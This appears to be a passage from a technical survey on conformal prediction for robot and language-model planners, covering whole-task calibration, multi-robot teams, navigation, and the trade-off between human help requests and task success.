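A robot has more occasions to ask for help during a long task, and it is also more likely to ask on each one. The user's target applies to the whole task, so the right action has to reach the threshold at every step. With more steps, the model is more likely to give the right action a low score at least once, and the threshold has to be low enough to include that action.

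### One score for a whole task

KnowNo can't use the separate steps of a task as calibration examples, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. A person labels the right action at each step, and the task's score is the lowest score that any of these actions received:

task score = min over steps t of f(xₜ)_yₜ

If the right actions in a three-step task score 0.80, 0.35 and 0.90, the task's score is the lowest of the three, 0.35. The planner then chooses a threshold from the task scores in the usual way and applies it at every step. Labelling 400 multi-step tasks took about four hours.

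The robot builds its prediction sets one step at a time, without knowing what the later steps will look like. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the lowest of several scores reaches the threshold exactly when all of them do. In at least 1 − ε of tasks, the right action is therefore in the prediction set at every step.

The calibration tasks include only situations a robot reaches by taking the right actions. As long as each prediction set contains the right action, the robot takes it, with or without help, and continues to face situations like those in the calibration tasks. If a prediction set omits the right action, the task already counts as one of the failures the guarantee allows, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what happens next.

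When a task has several correct plans, calibration follows only the one that takes the highest-scoring acceptable option at each step. A person who answers the robot's questions has to follow the same rule, so KnowNo lists the options from highest to lowest score and has the person choose the first acceptable one. If a robot may pick up three blocks in any order and the person chooses a different acceptable block, the robot follows a plan that the guarantee doesn't cover.

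### How a rare low score affects every step

If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a task of T steps would need coverage of 0.85^(1/T) per step to succeed 85% of the time:

| Steps | Coverage needed per step | Steps that may miss the right action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

In a ten-step task, the threshold can exclude the right action in only about one of every 60 steps, so it depends on the steps where the model gives the right action unusually low confidence rather than on typical steps.

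For example, suppose a model gives the right action a score of 0.05 in 2% of steps and at least 0.60 in all the others. Among eight-step tasks, 14.9% contain a low score. That is within the tolerated 15%, so with a very large calibration set the threshold stays at 0.60 or higher. Among nine-step tasks, 16.6% contain a low score, and the threshold drops to 0.05 at every step, including those where the right action scores at least 0.60.

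Steps in a real task are rarely independent. If the low scores all come from the same few tasks, such as those with an unfamiliar object, the threshold can stay higher. Whole-task calibration accounts for this because a task with five low scores counts as one bad task. A designer could instead divide the tolerated failures among the steps, allowing 1.5% for each of ten steps. This division is safe however the errors are distributed, but it leads to unneeded questions when they cluster.

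### Help per step and help per task

Ren and colleagues tested whole-task calibration in the food-sorting experiment mentioned earlier. A robot arm sorted three toy items for a simulated person who liked healthy food, such as eggs and fruit, and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The prompt revealed only some of these preferences. The two methods that asked for help, KnowNo and Simple Set, each had 50 trials on the real robot. The researchers set nominal targets of 75% for KnowNo and 58% for Simple Set so that their plan success matched.

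| | KnowNo | Simple Set | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan success | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Task success | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Average set size | 1.72 | 2.04 | – |
| Steps with a request | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with a request | 92% | 100% | 0% |

If the model were right about 74% of the time at each of three independent steps, it would get all three right 41% of the time, which is the figure in the last column.

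KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and Simple Set at 72%, a gap of 14 percentage points, but the gap in trials needing help was only 8 points. If each trial took three steps and the requests were independent, these rates would lead to requests in 93% and 98% of trials. When nearly every trial contains a question, removing one question seldom leaves a trial with none. KnowNo asked about four fewer questions per ten trials than Simple Set, but it finished only four of its 50 trials without help, and that difference from Simple Set could be due to chance.

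The help rates per step and per task can also diverge because requests cluster. A robot that asks for help at 10% of steps in ten-step tasks could ask once in every task, or it could ask at every step of one task in ten and complete the rest alone. If requests were independent, it would interrupt 65% of tasks, and it could ask at no more than 6.7% of steps for half of the tasks to run without a question. CoFineLLM's planner asked at 9.7% of steps and interrupted half of its missions.

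### Teams of robots

A team makes several decisions at each time step, so the number of decisions grows with both task length and team size. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction*, extended KnowNo's method to teams doing simulated housework. A single planner for the whole team would have to score every combination of actions, and 15 robots with 28 possible actions each have about 5 × 10²¹ combinations.

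The S-ATLAS planner has the robots choose in turn. Each robot's language model takes as input the task, the team's earlier actions and the choices other robots have just made, then scores that robot's 28 actions. Fifteen robots need 420 scores per time step. Each robot has its own prediction set, so a person can see which robot needs help. A mission's score is the lowest score of any correct action across all robots and time steps. A single threshold applies to the whole team.

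Before asking a person, a robot can ask its teammates to choose again in a different order. In one mission, the first robot couldn't decide whether to go to a water bottle or to the closed fridge containing it. When another robot chose first, only the fridge remained in its set. One reordering removed the uncertainty in two of five such missions. Wang, He and Kantaros argue that the guarantee still holds because the order is random in calibration too. But the robots keep a new order because it produced single-option sets, and this favours orders in which the model is confident, even if it is wrong.

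The main tests did not use reordering. They covered 110 missions with teams of 1, 3, 10 or 15 robots and used 30 calibration missions for each test mission.

| Model | Help rate per decision, 90% target | Help rate per decision, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 40% |

With GPT-3.5, the team completed 94.6% of missions at the 90% target and 96.6% at the 95% target. With only 30 calibration missions, a 95% target sets the threshold at the lowest score that any right action received in them. A low score for one right action by one robot can therefore determine how often the whole team asks for help.

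Even when the help-request rate per decision is low, the chance of at least one request grows with the number of decisions. If GPT-3.5's rate of 4.4% per decision applied to every team and requests were independent, a single robot making 15 decisions would ask for help at least once in 49% of missions. A team of 15 robots making four decisions each would ask at least once in 93% of missions. The figure for large teams may be lower, because many of their robots have nothing to do and staying idle is an easy choice.

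Wang, He and Kantaros give these help rates for all team sizes together, but they report accuracy without help for each size:

| Robots | Time steps allowed | Missions right without help, GPT-3.5 | Missions right without help, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 9 | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 95% | 60% |
| 15 | 4 | 87.5% | 0% |

The team must ask for help in a share of missions at least as large as the gap between this accuracy and the target. To complete 90% of missions with 15 robots, a planner using Llama-3-8B would have to ask in at least 90% of them, while one using GPT-3.5 might need to ask in only 2.5%. There were only eight missions with 15 robots. Team size alone doesn't determine the need for help. Ten robots did better than three on missions with the same range of subtasks, probably because the larger team finished in about four time steps instead of seven.

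Choosing each robot's action separately also reduced requests. With two robots, Llama-3-8B and a 90% target, the help rate was 8% for S-ATLAS and 30% for a planner that scored all 784 pairs of actions. If the 8% counts each robot's decision separately, as in the main tests, S-ATLAS would ask for help at about 15% of time steps, which is about half the other planner's rate.

Wang, He and Kantaros also had GPT-3.5 propose four joint actions for the team, much as KnowNo does for one robot. The four included a valid action in 95% of steps with one robot, 48% with three and 20% with ten. With ten robots, a person would have had to supply the team's next action in 80% of steps.

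### Adjusting for confidence along a route

Whole-task calibration can lead to very large prediction sets, as recent work on navigation shows. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. ENCP calibrates on whole routes, as KnowNo does, but first adjusts each action's nonconformity score for the model's confidence at that step:

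adjusted score = (1 − p) / (2 − p_max)

Here p is the action's probability and p_max is the probability of the most likely action. An action enters the set if p is at least 1 − q̂ · (2 − p_max), so the cut-off changes from step to step with p_max. With q̂ at 0.6, an action needs a probability of at least 0.37 when the top action has 0.95, but only 0.04 when the top action has 0.40. The sets are therefore larger where the model's confidence is low.

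The adjustment works well if the model makes its mistakes when it is unsure. Confident mistakes can make the sets much larger. Suppose the model gives a wrong action a probability of 0.98 and the right one 0.01. The right action's adjusted score is then 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. If this score becomes q̂, every action enters the set at any step where the top probability is below about 0.97. An unadjusted probability threshold of 0.01 would still exclude actions with probabilities below 0.01.

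The table shows results for DUET, one of four navigation models that Feliren and colleagues tested. The comparison method treats every step as a separate calibration example.

| Target | Separate steps: coverage per step, set size | ENCP: coverage per step, set size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4%, 2.6 | 96.5%, 6.7 |
| 80% | 72.9%, 1.4 | 93.6%, 6.1 |
| 70% | 60.8%, 1.0 | 89.7%, 5.2 |

At the 70% target, an agent calibrated on separate steps would almost never ask for help, while ENCP left an average of five actions open. The comparison changes both the unit of calibration and the score, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the adjustment. The separate-step method's coverage was probably low partly because the models had trained in the calibration buildings but not in the test buildings, which likely made them overconfident there.

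ENCP's coverage of whole routes matched its targets when the calibration and test routes came from the same pool. In new buildings, it fell below target for five of the six combinations of model and dataset, even though coverage per step was high.

Feliren and colleagues also simulated help requests, with software supplying the right action. Without help, DUET completed 71.2% of routes. When it asked for help only if the prediction set held more than eight actions, it completed 91.1% of routes and asked at 32.3% of steps. When it asked if the set held more than one action, it completed 98.8% and asked at 68.7% of steps. Asking only when the set is large can therefore avoid many requests, but the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to these assisted routes, because each answer changes what the agent sees next.

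### Turning back instead of asking

A robot that can undo a wrong move can do so instead of asking for help. In *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot searches an unfamiliar home for an object, such as a chair or a bed, without ever asking a person for help. A vision-language model scores the directions the robot could take. The robot discards those below a conformal threshold and follows the best of the rest. If none is left, it goes back to an earlier position and tries another direction.

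Chen and colleagues calibrate on 500 simulated searches, looking in each for the path to the goal whose lowest action score is highest. Suppose one path has scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.5 and 0.4. KnowNo's rule would follow the highest score at each step, which leads down the first path, and record 0.1. CPNav's rule records 0.4 from the second path, which allows a higher threshold. But a robot that follows the highest score still takes the first path, so the guarantee depends on the robot being able to turn back and try the second.

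With a 70% target, the threshold was low (0.06), so CPNav discarded only the least promising directions. In simulation, this raised the success rate from 81.0% to 86.0% on one set of homes and from 68.5% to 77.0% on another. On a real robot, CPNav succeeded in 20 of 24 trials, compared with 16 without calibration.

Backtracking takes time and distance. On the first set of homes, CPNav travelled 29.2 metres on average, less than the 35.4 metres without calibration but well above the 17.6 metres for STRIVE, a method that succeeded 82.5% of the time. CPNav's guarantee also assumes that the robot moves reliably and has enough steps to try every direction it kept. The approach suits searches, where a wrong turn does no lasting damage, better than kitchen tasks, where some mistakes, such as melting a plastic bowl, can't be undone.

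### Choosing the threshold from complete runs

The methods above calibrate on the scores of correct actions, so their guarantees cover the choice of action and depend on everything else going well. Liu and colleagues' robot hands control to an expert when it predicts that its next movement will be wrong. They instead count how many complete tasks fail at each candidate threshold, whether the cause is a poor decision, a dropped object or the expert's own mistake. This test doesn't require labels for correct actions, but an expert has to be available during the runs.

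Each candidate threshold needs its own runs, because an expert's intervention changes what happens afterwards. For the same reason, a more cautious threshold doesn't always produce more requests over a whole task. With ten candidates and 200 calibration tasks, calibration would take 2,000 runs. That is practical in simulation but would be slow on a real robot.

The experiments used three robot-control models on four groups of tasks, including one group of long tasks. The expert was another trained model rather than a person.

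| Control model | Other tasks: target, decisions handed over | Long tasks: target, decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 65%, 14–17% | 35%, 35% |
| OpenVLA | 75%, 27–32% | 40%, 45% |
| π₀-FAST | 80%, 42–45% | 40%, 66% |

Long tasks needed the most help even though their targets were much lower. With π₀-FAST, handing 66% of decisions to the expert raised success on long tasks only from 34.2% to 42.7%. In KnowNo's theory, a right answer always makes the step succeed, but here the expert can fail too, and the robot's own movements between requests can still make the task fail.

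The timing of help requests mattered more than their number. Across all tasks, π₀-FAST succeeded 62.8% of the time without help. Handing over 49% of decisions at random raised this to 65.5%, while handing over the same share according to the learned estimate raised it to 72.0%. Thresholds based on the spread of the model's possible actions required help with 59% of decisions but raised success to only 70.2%.

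### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Guaranteed with the chosen probability | Cost in requests |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Every set contains the right action, so the plan succeeds if people answer correctly | 58% of steps at a 75% target |
| S-ATLAS | The same, for every robot in the team | 4.4% of decisions at a 90% target, with GPT-3.5 |
| ENCP | Every set contains the right action on a route without help | 68.7% of steps if the agent asks about every set with several actions |
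| CPNav | A path to the goal remains after the robot discards directions | None, but longer journeys |
| Complete runs | The finished task succeeds, with 95% confidence in the chosen threshold | 21% to 49% of decisions on average, depending on the control model |

These help-request rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, models and targets all differ. A decision in S-ATLAS is a whole action, such as going to the fridge, while a decision in Liu and colleagues' tests is a short burst of movement, and one household task contains many of those.

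The methods also differ in how easily a user can change the target. KnowNo's calibration tasks follow the correct actions, which don't depend on the threshold, so one labelled set works for every target. When calibration uses complete runs, a new target may require untested thresholds, each of which needs new runs. Liu and colleagues also recalibrate whenever they add the expert's corrections to the robot's stored examples, because the corrections change how the robot behaves. In their tests, the robot asked for less help as corrections accumulated.

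## How should the burden on people be weighed against task success?

A user who raises a robot's target success rate prevents some failures but has to answer more questions. The choice of target therefore depends on how much worse a failure is than an interruption. With CoFineLLM's planner, for example, raising the target from 85% to 95% increased coverage by 1.7 percentage points, but the share of missions with at least one request rose from 7.8% to 50.2%. The robot asked for help in about 25 more missions for each additional mission that succeeded.

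### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose a robot's preferred action has a probability p of being right. If a wrong action costs C_f, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_f. Asking a person who always answers correctly costs C_a and prevents the failure. The robot should therefore ask when

(1 − p) · C_f > C_a

Suppose a question takes 10 seconds of a person's time. If bringing the wrong soda would waste a minute, the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 17%. If putting the wrong bowl in the microwave would waste an hour of the person's time, it should ask when that chance is above 0.3%.

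A question is worth less if the answer may be wrong. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) work out when a robot that has failed at a task should ask a person about the cause instead of relying on its own diagnosis. Their example assigns a penalty of 1 to the right repair, 11 to a wrong one and 3 to a question. If people always answered correctly, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis had less than a 70% chance of being right. Their simulated person gives a right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, which lowers the cut-off to 59%. Doubling the penalty for a question to 6 lowers the cut-off further, to 24%, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

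### Why one conformal threshold doesn't apply this rule

The table compares the two rules with penalties of 10 for a failure and 3 for a question, and a conformal threshold of 0.21. In this example, the invented scores are the true probabilities and people answer correctly.

| Scores | Expected cost of acting alone | Cost rule | Conformal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78, 0.22 | 2.2 | act | ask |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 6.0 | ask | act |

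The conformal planner asks for help in the safer scenario and acts in the riskier one because it checks whether a second option reaches the threshold, not how likely the top option is to be wrong. Its guarantee still holds, since it limits failures only on average. The guarantee also treats all failures alike. If a choice between two sodas and a choice between two bowls get the same scores, the robot makes the same decision in both cases, even though picking the wrong bowl could start a fire.

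The earlier rule that produces the fewest multi-option sets comes closer to the cost rule because it depends only on the top option's probability. The two rules match if all failures are equally bad and all questions are equally burdensome.

But the cost rule needs accurate probabilities, which conformal prediction doesn't need. If a model is right 60% of the time when it gives a score of 0.90, the robot estimates the cost of acting alone at 1 when it is really 4, and fails to ask. Temperature scaling, which rarely changes how often a conformal planner asks, could therefore help a planner that follows the cost rule.

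Pathak and Krishna tested whether six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters would apply the rule themselves. The models looked at images of a simulated robot arm that had dropped an object and chose either to diagnose the cause or to ask. Their stated confidence was useless for this decision, with one model giving 50% in every case and another 100%. The models were also told the penalty for asking, which varied from 1 to 10. At the two main models' accuracy of about 32%, asking was worthwhile up to a penalty of about 5.3. But three of the six models asked every time whatever the penalty, and a fourth asked only 19% to 29% of the time. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision on a model's measured accuracy and the stated penalties, not on its confidence.

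### Requests per rescued task

A simple way to compare planners is to divide the help rate by the gain in success:

requests per rescued task = help rate / (success with help − success without help)

In the kitchen experiment by Ren and colleagues, help raised KnowNo's plan success from 62% to 87% at a help rate of 67%, or about 2.7 requests per additional success (0.67/0.25). Simple Set made about 3.2 requests per additional success for the same gain. On average, KnowNo's requests were worth making if a failure was at least 2.7 times as bad as a request. In the food-sorting experiment, assuming three steps per trial, KnowNo made about 5.0 requests per additional successful trial and Simple Set made about 6.2.

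When an instruction has two equally likely meanings, even a perfect planner must ask for help twice, on average, for each failure it prevents, because it would have guessed right half the time anyway.

These ratios are averages over all requests, and the last few requests usually prevent fewer failures than the first. A better way to compare two targets is to divide the extra requests by the extra successes. For CoFineLLM's planner, this gave 25 extra interrupted missions per extra success. If a failed mission is ten times as bad as an interrupted one, the 85% target is the better choice.

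### What a request costs the person

Neither of the usual measures captures the whole burden on people:

| Burden | Help rate | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Being interrupted | Counts interruptions, but ignores their timing | Doesn't measure it |
| Reading a longer list | Doesn't measure it | Measures it, but includes single-option sets that nobody reads |
| Answering a question | Counts easy and hard questions equally | Doesn't measure difficulty |
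| Physically correcting the robot | Counts a correction as one request | Doesn't measure it |

A robot that asks ten quick questions has the same help rate as one that needs ten corrections by remote control. The policy-steering method described earlier distinguishes the two kinds of request because it chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting a correction.

Interruptions can bother people even when they do little harm to their work. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 people memorised ten words and walked to a workstation to write them down. On the way, a robot asked which station they were heading for so that it could fetch the right pen. People remembered the words only slightly less well when the robot asked questions, but they rated it as more distracting and significantly less helpful than when it asked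 nothing. The trial without questions always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

Asking for help doesn't necessarily make a robot seem incompetent, and *VADER* (2024) includes a user study meant to test this. Participants agreed significantly more often that they could help the robot successfully when it asked than when it didn't. This is evidence that people could act on the requests, but it doesn't show that they trusted the robot more.

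Timing matters most when the same people have other urgent work. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulated two delivery robots using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German hospital. Staff had to load, receive and sometimes clean the robots. When the software chose robot missions to minimise late deliveries, 46% of the missions began while all the workers who carry items around the hospital were busy, compared with 18% when missions were chosen at random. A rule that used a robot only when someone was free to help it halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly because it used the robots less. These were requests for physical help, but a robot could also postpone a question about a drawer until someone was free.

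A robot can also estimate how much workload a question will add. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a robot that picks up pieces of food for people who can't feed themselves. They first had 106 people answer a robot's questions while doing other tasks and rate the workload. They used these ratings to train a model that predicts the workload of the next question from its type, its difficulty and the questions before it. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the best way to pick up the food is greater than the predicted workload times a weight.

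In a study with 19 people, this robot had 26% higher task success than one that never asked for help, and it increased workload 47% less than one that always asked. But giving more weight to workload can lead to worse service. In simulation, average success was 0.67 when the workload model came from people without mobility limitations, but 0.34 when it came from people with limitations and therapists simulating them, which was only slightly better than the 0.29 for never asking.

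Some penalties for asking questions measure something other than the effort of answering. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), a method for robots that search for objects, penalizes types of question more heavily if they reveal more. The aim is to give a robot less credit when it relies on informative hints, so a question can carry a large penalty even if a person could answer it in a second.

### What happens when people answer wrongly?

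If people sometimes answer wrongly, which KnowNo's guarantee doesn't allow for, the robot can fail even when the right option is in the set. Let h be the share of answers that are wrong. Wrong answers then affect h times the help rate of all scenarios, so

guaranteed success = (1 − ε) − h · help rate

The loss can be smaller than this, because some wrong answers occur when the right option was missing anyway. With h = 0.1, a lower target can give a better guarantee:

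| Target | Help rate | Largest loss from wrong answers | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 6 points | 89% |
| 92% | 20% | 2 points | 90% |

Raising the target from 92% to 95% adds 40 requests per 100 scenarios to cover three more right options. Four of the 40 extra answers may be wrong, which would more than cancel the gain. In general, a higher target improves the guarantee only if each extra success takes fewer than 1/h extra requests. CoFineLLM's planner interrupts 25 missions for each extra success, so wrong answers in more than 4% of those missions could cancel the benefit of the higher target.

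For tasks with several steps, the help rate in the formula becomes the average number of requests per task. KnowNo's food-sorting robot made about 1.7 requests per trial, so if 10% of answers were wrong, its guaranteed success rate would fall from 75% to about 58%. Calibrating on complete runs, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

The robot can also misunderstand a correct answer, which for the guarantee counts as a wrong answer. In Pathak and Krishna's experiment, the simulated person at first named the cause in nearly the same words as the listed options. When the replies instead described the cause as a bystander might, such as by saying that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, success after asking fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another. Two other models were barely affected.

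### How do people choose from a prediction set?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a preregistered trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists of three options. The 450 participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set that was about as likely as the top three to contain the right answer. The difference in accuracy between conformal sets and three-option lists was significant on all three tasks, but people with conformal sets weren't consistently faster.

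The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size also indicated how uncertain the model was. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 options, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a drop small enough to be chance. People were most accurate when the set had one option, but those examples were also easier, and people without suggestions did better on them too.

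On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so the model alone did better than people who saw its suggestions. The same was true on the task about types of names. A robot's question is more useful when only the person has the answer, such as which drink they want. If the question is whether a tray can go in the oven, the person may know less than the model, and asking could make a failure more likely.

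*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prediction set doesn't tell people how likely each option in it is, so there is no single best way to choose from it. A cautious person might pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while another might pick whichever looks most familiar. People may also misread the coverage rate as the chance that the set in front of them contains the right answer, although it is an average over all sets.

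In Liang and colleagues' test of KnowNo with GPT-4, the counts given earlier imply that the right option was in 91% of the sets that led to a question, but in only 62.5% of those on which the robot acted alone. About one question in 11 therefore left out what the person wanted. If the person feels obliged to choose from the list in those cases, the robot takes a wrong action instead of stopping safely.

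These studies don't show whether people become careless after months of questions. Participants in Mannem's study completed 16 short trials, and Banerjee's workload study took about an hour and a half.

### Asking only when the options differ

A robot doesn't need to ask which of two options a person prefers if either would do. *SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies this idea to self-driving cars. One language model proposes several paths, and a second scores them as lettered options. A conformal threshold then removes the unlikely ones. If the remaining paths are similar enough, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted collision risk. If they differ too much, or if none remains, a person takes over.

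The similarity cut-off, a number between 0 and 1, mostly determined how often the planner handed a decision to a person. With a 90% coverage target, raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.95 increased the share of decisions handed over from 0% to 35%. With the cut-off at 0.95, lowering the coverage target to 70% reduced that share only to 32%.

In the same test, KnowNo handed every decision to a person. Lowering its coverage target from 90% to 50% cut its average set from 4.70 paths to 2.24, but every set still contained more than one path, so the person chose from a shorter list and was interrupted just as often. The comparison with SafePath isn't at equal coverage, since KnowNo exceeded its 90% target by 7 percentage points while SafePath fell 3 points short.

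Doula and colleagues report an average collision rate of 0.13%, compared with 0.44% for an earlier language-model planner. They measured this with no human involvement, so it doesn't show how much safety a person would add. Conformal prediction ensures that the set usually contains a safe path, but the car may choose a different one. The guarantee extends to the chosen path only if similar paths are equally safe, and the software judges similarity by comparing text embeddings. Similar text can describe actions that aren't interchangeable. For example, the descriptions of putting a Coke in the top drawer and in the bottom one may differ by a single word, but the person may want only one of these actions.

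### Choosing a more informative question

When there are too many options to list, a robot may need to ask several questions, but choosing them well can reduce how many it needs. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses the question expected to leave the smallest prediction set.

Suppose a person wants one of four equally likely cups: a red one on the shelf, a red one in the sink, a red one on the table or a blue one on the table. If the robot asks about colour, the answer leaves three cups three-quarters of the time and one otherwise, so the expected set size is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. If it asks where the cup is, the answer leaves two cups half the time and one otherwise, for an expected size of 1.5, so the robot should ask about location first.

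The usual approach is to pick the question that most reduces entropy, but this relies on the model's probabilities, which are often overconfident. Chan and colleagues choose questions by set size instead. High entropy forces the average set to be large, as in the entropy limit given earlier, so a question that leads to smaller sets lowers the upper bound on the remaining uncertainty.

Each answer changes the model's scores, so the threshold has to change during the conversation. Calibrating separately for every possible conversation would be impractical, since 20 available questions can form 3.2 million sequences of five. Chan and colleagues instead calibrate one threshold for each number of questions asked, using randomly chosen or simulated conversations. The coverage guarantee therefore holds on average over conversations of the same length, but may not hold for the particular questions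 the method selects.

In the guessing game 20 Questions, the method was more accurate and needed fewer questions than earlier approaches based on entropy. On simulated medical interviews, its accuracy was competitive with that of a model given all the information at once. Language models both asked and answered the questions in the game, so the results measure the number of questions but not the effort of answering them. A household robot choosing between only two plausible bowls would gain nothing from the method, because one ordinary question is enough to identify the right bowl.

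### A fixed guarantee or the lowest total cost?

The main advantage of a fixed success guarantee is that nobody has to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent a failure such as a broken microwave. The guarantee also holds when confidence scores are overconfident, and an operator can check it by counting failures. The strongest objection is that choosing a success target still makes this trade-off, without stating it. A user who chose a 95% target over 85% for CoFineLLM's planner would be accepting 25 interrupted missions per extra success, probably without knowing it.

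Minimising total cost requires designers to assign an explicit cost to each question. The robot can then ask sooner about a bowl, where a mistake could start a fire, than about a soda, and wait when people are busy. The strongest objection is that the result depends on numbers that are hard to obtain. In Pathak and Krishna's example, raising the cost of a question from 3 to 6 moved the cut-off from 59% to 24%, and few users could say which cost was right. Defenders of this approach can answer that designers can measure a model's accuracy and people's workload, and that even a rough estimate is enough to rank a fire as worse than the wrong soda.

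A designer could combine the two by setting a strict success target for dangerous actions and using the cost rule for the rest. The dangerous actions would need their own calibration set, because an overall guarantee can hold even if failures are concentrated among them, and that set can't be small. With 100 scenarios, a 95% success target and the 1% risk of missing it that Ren and colleagues accept, the threshold has to be the lowest score that any right option received. One very low score could then make the robot ask about nearly every dangerous action.
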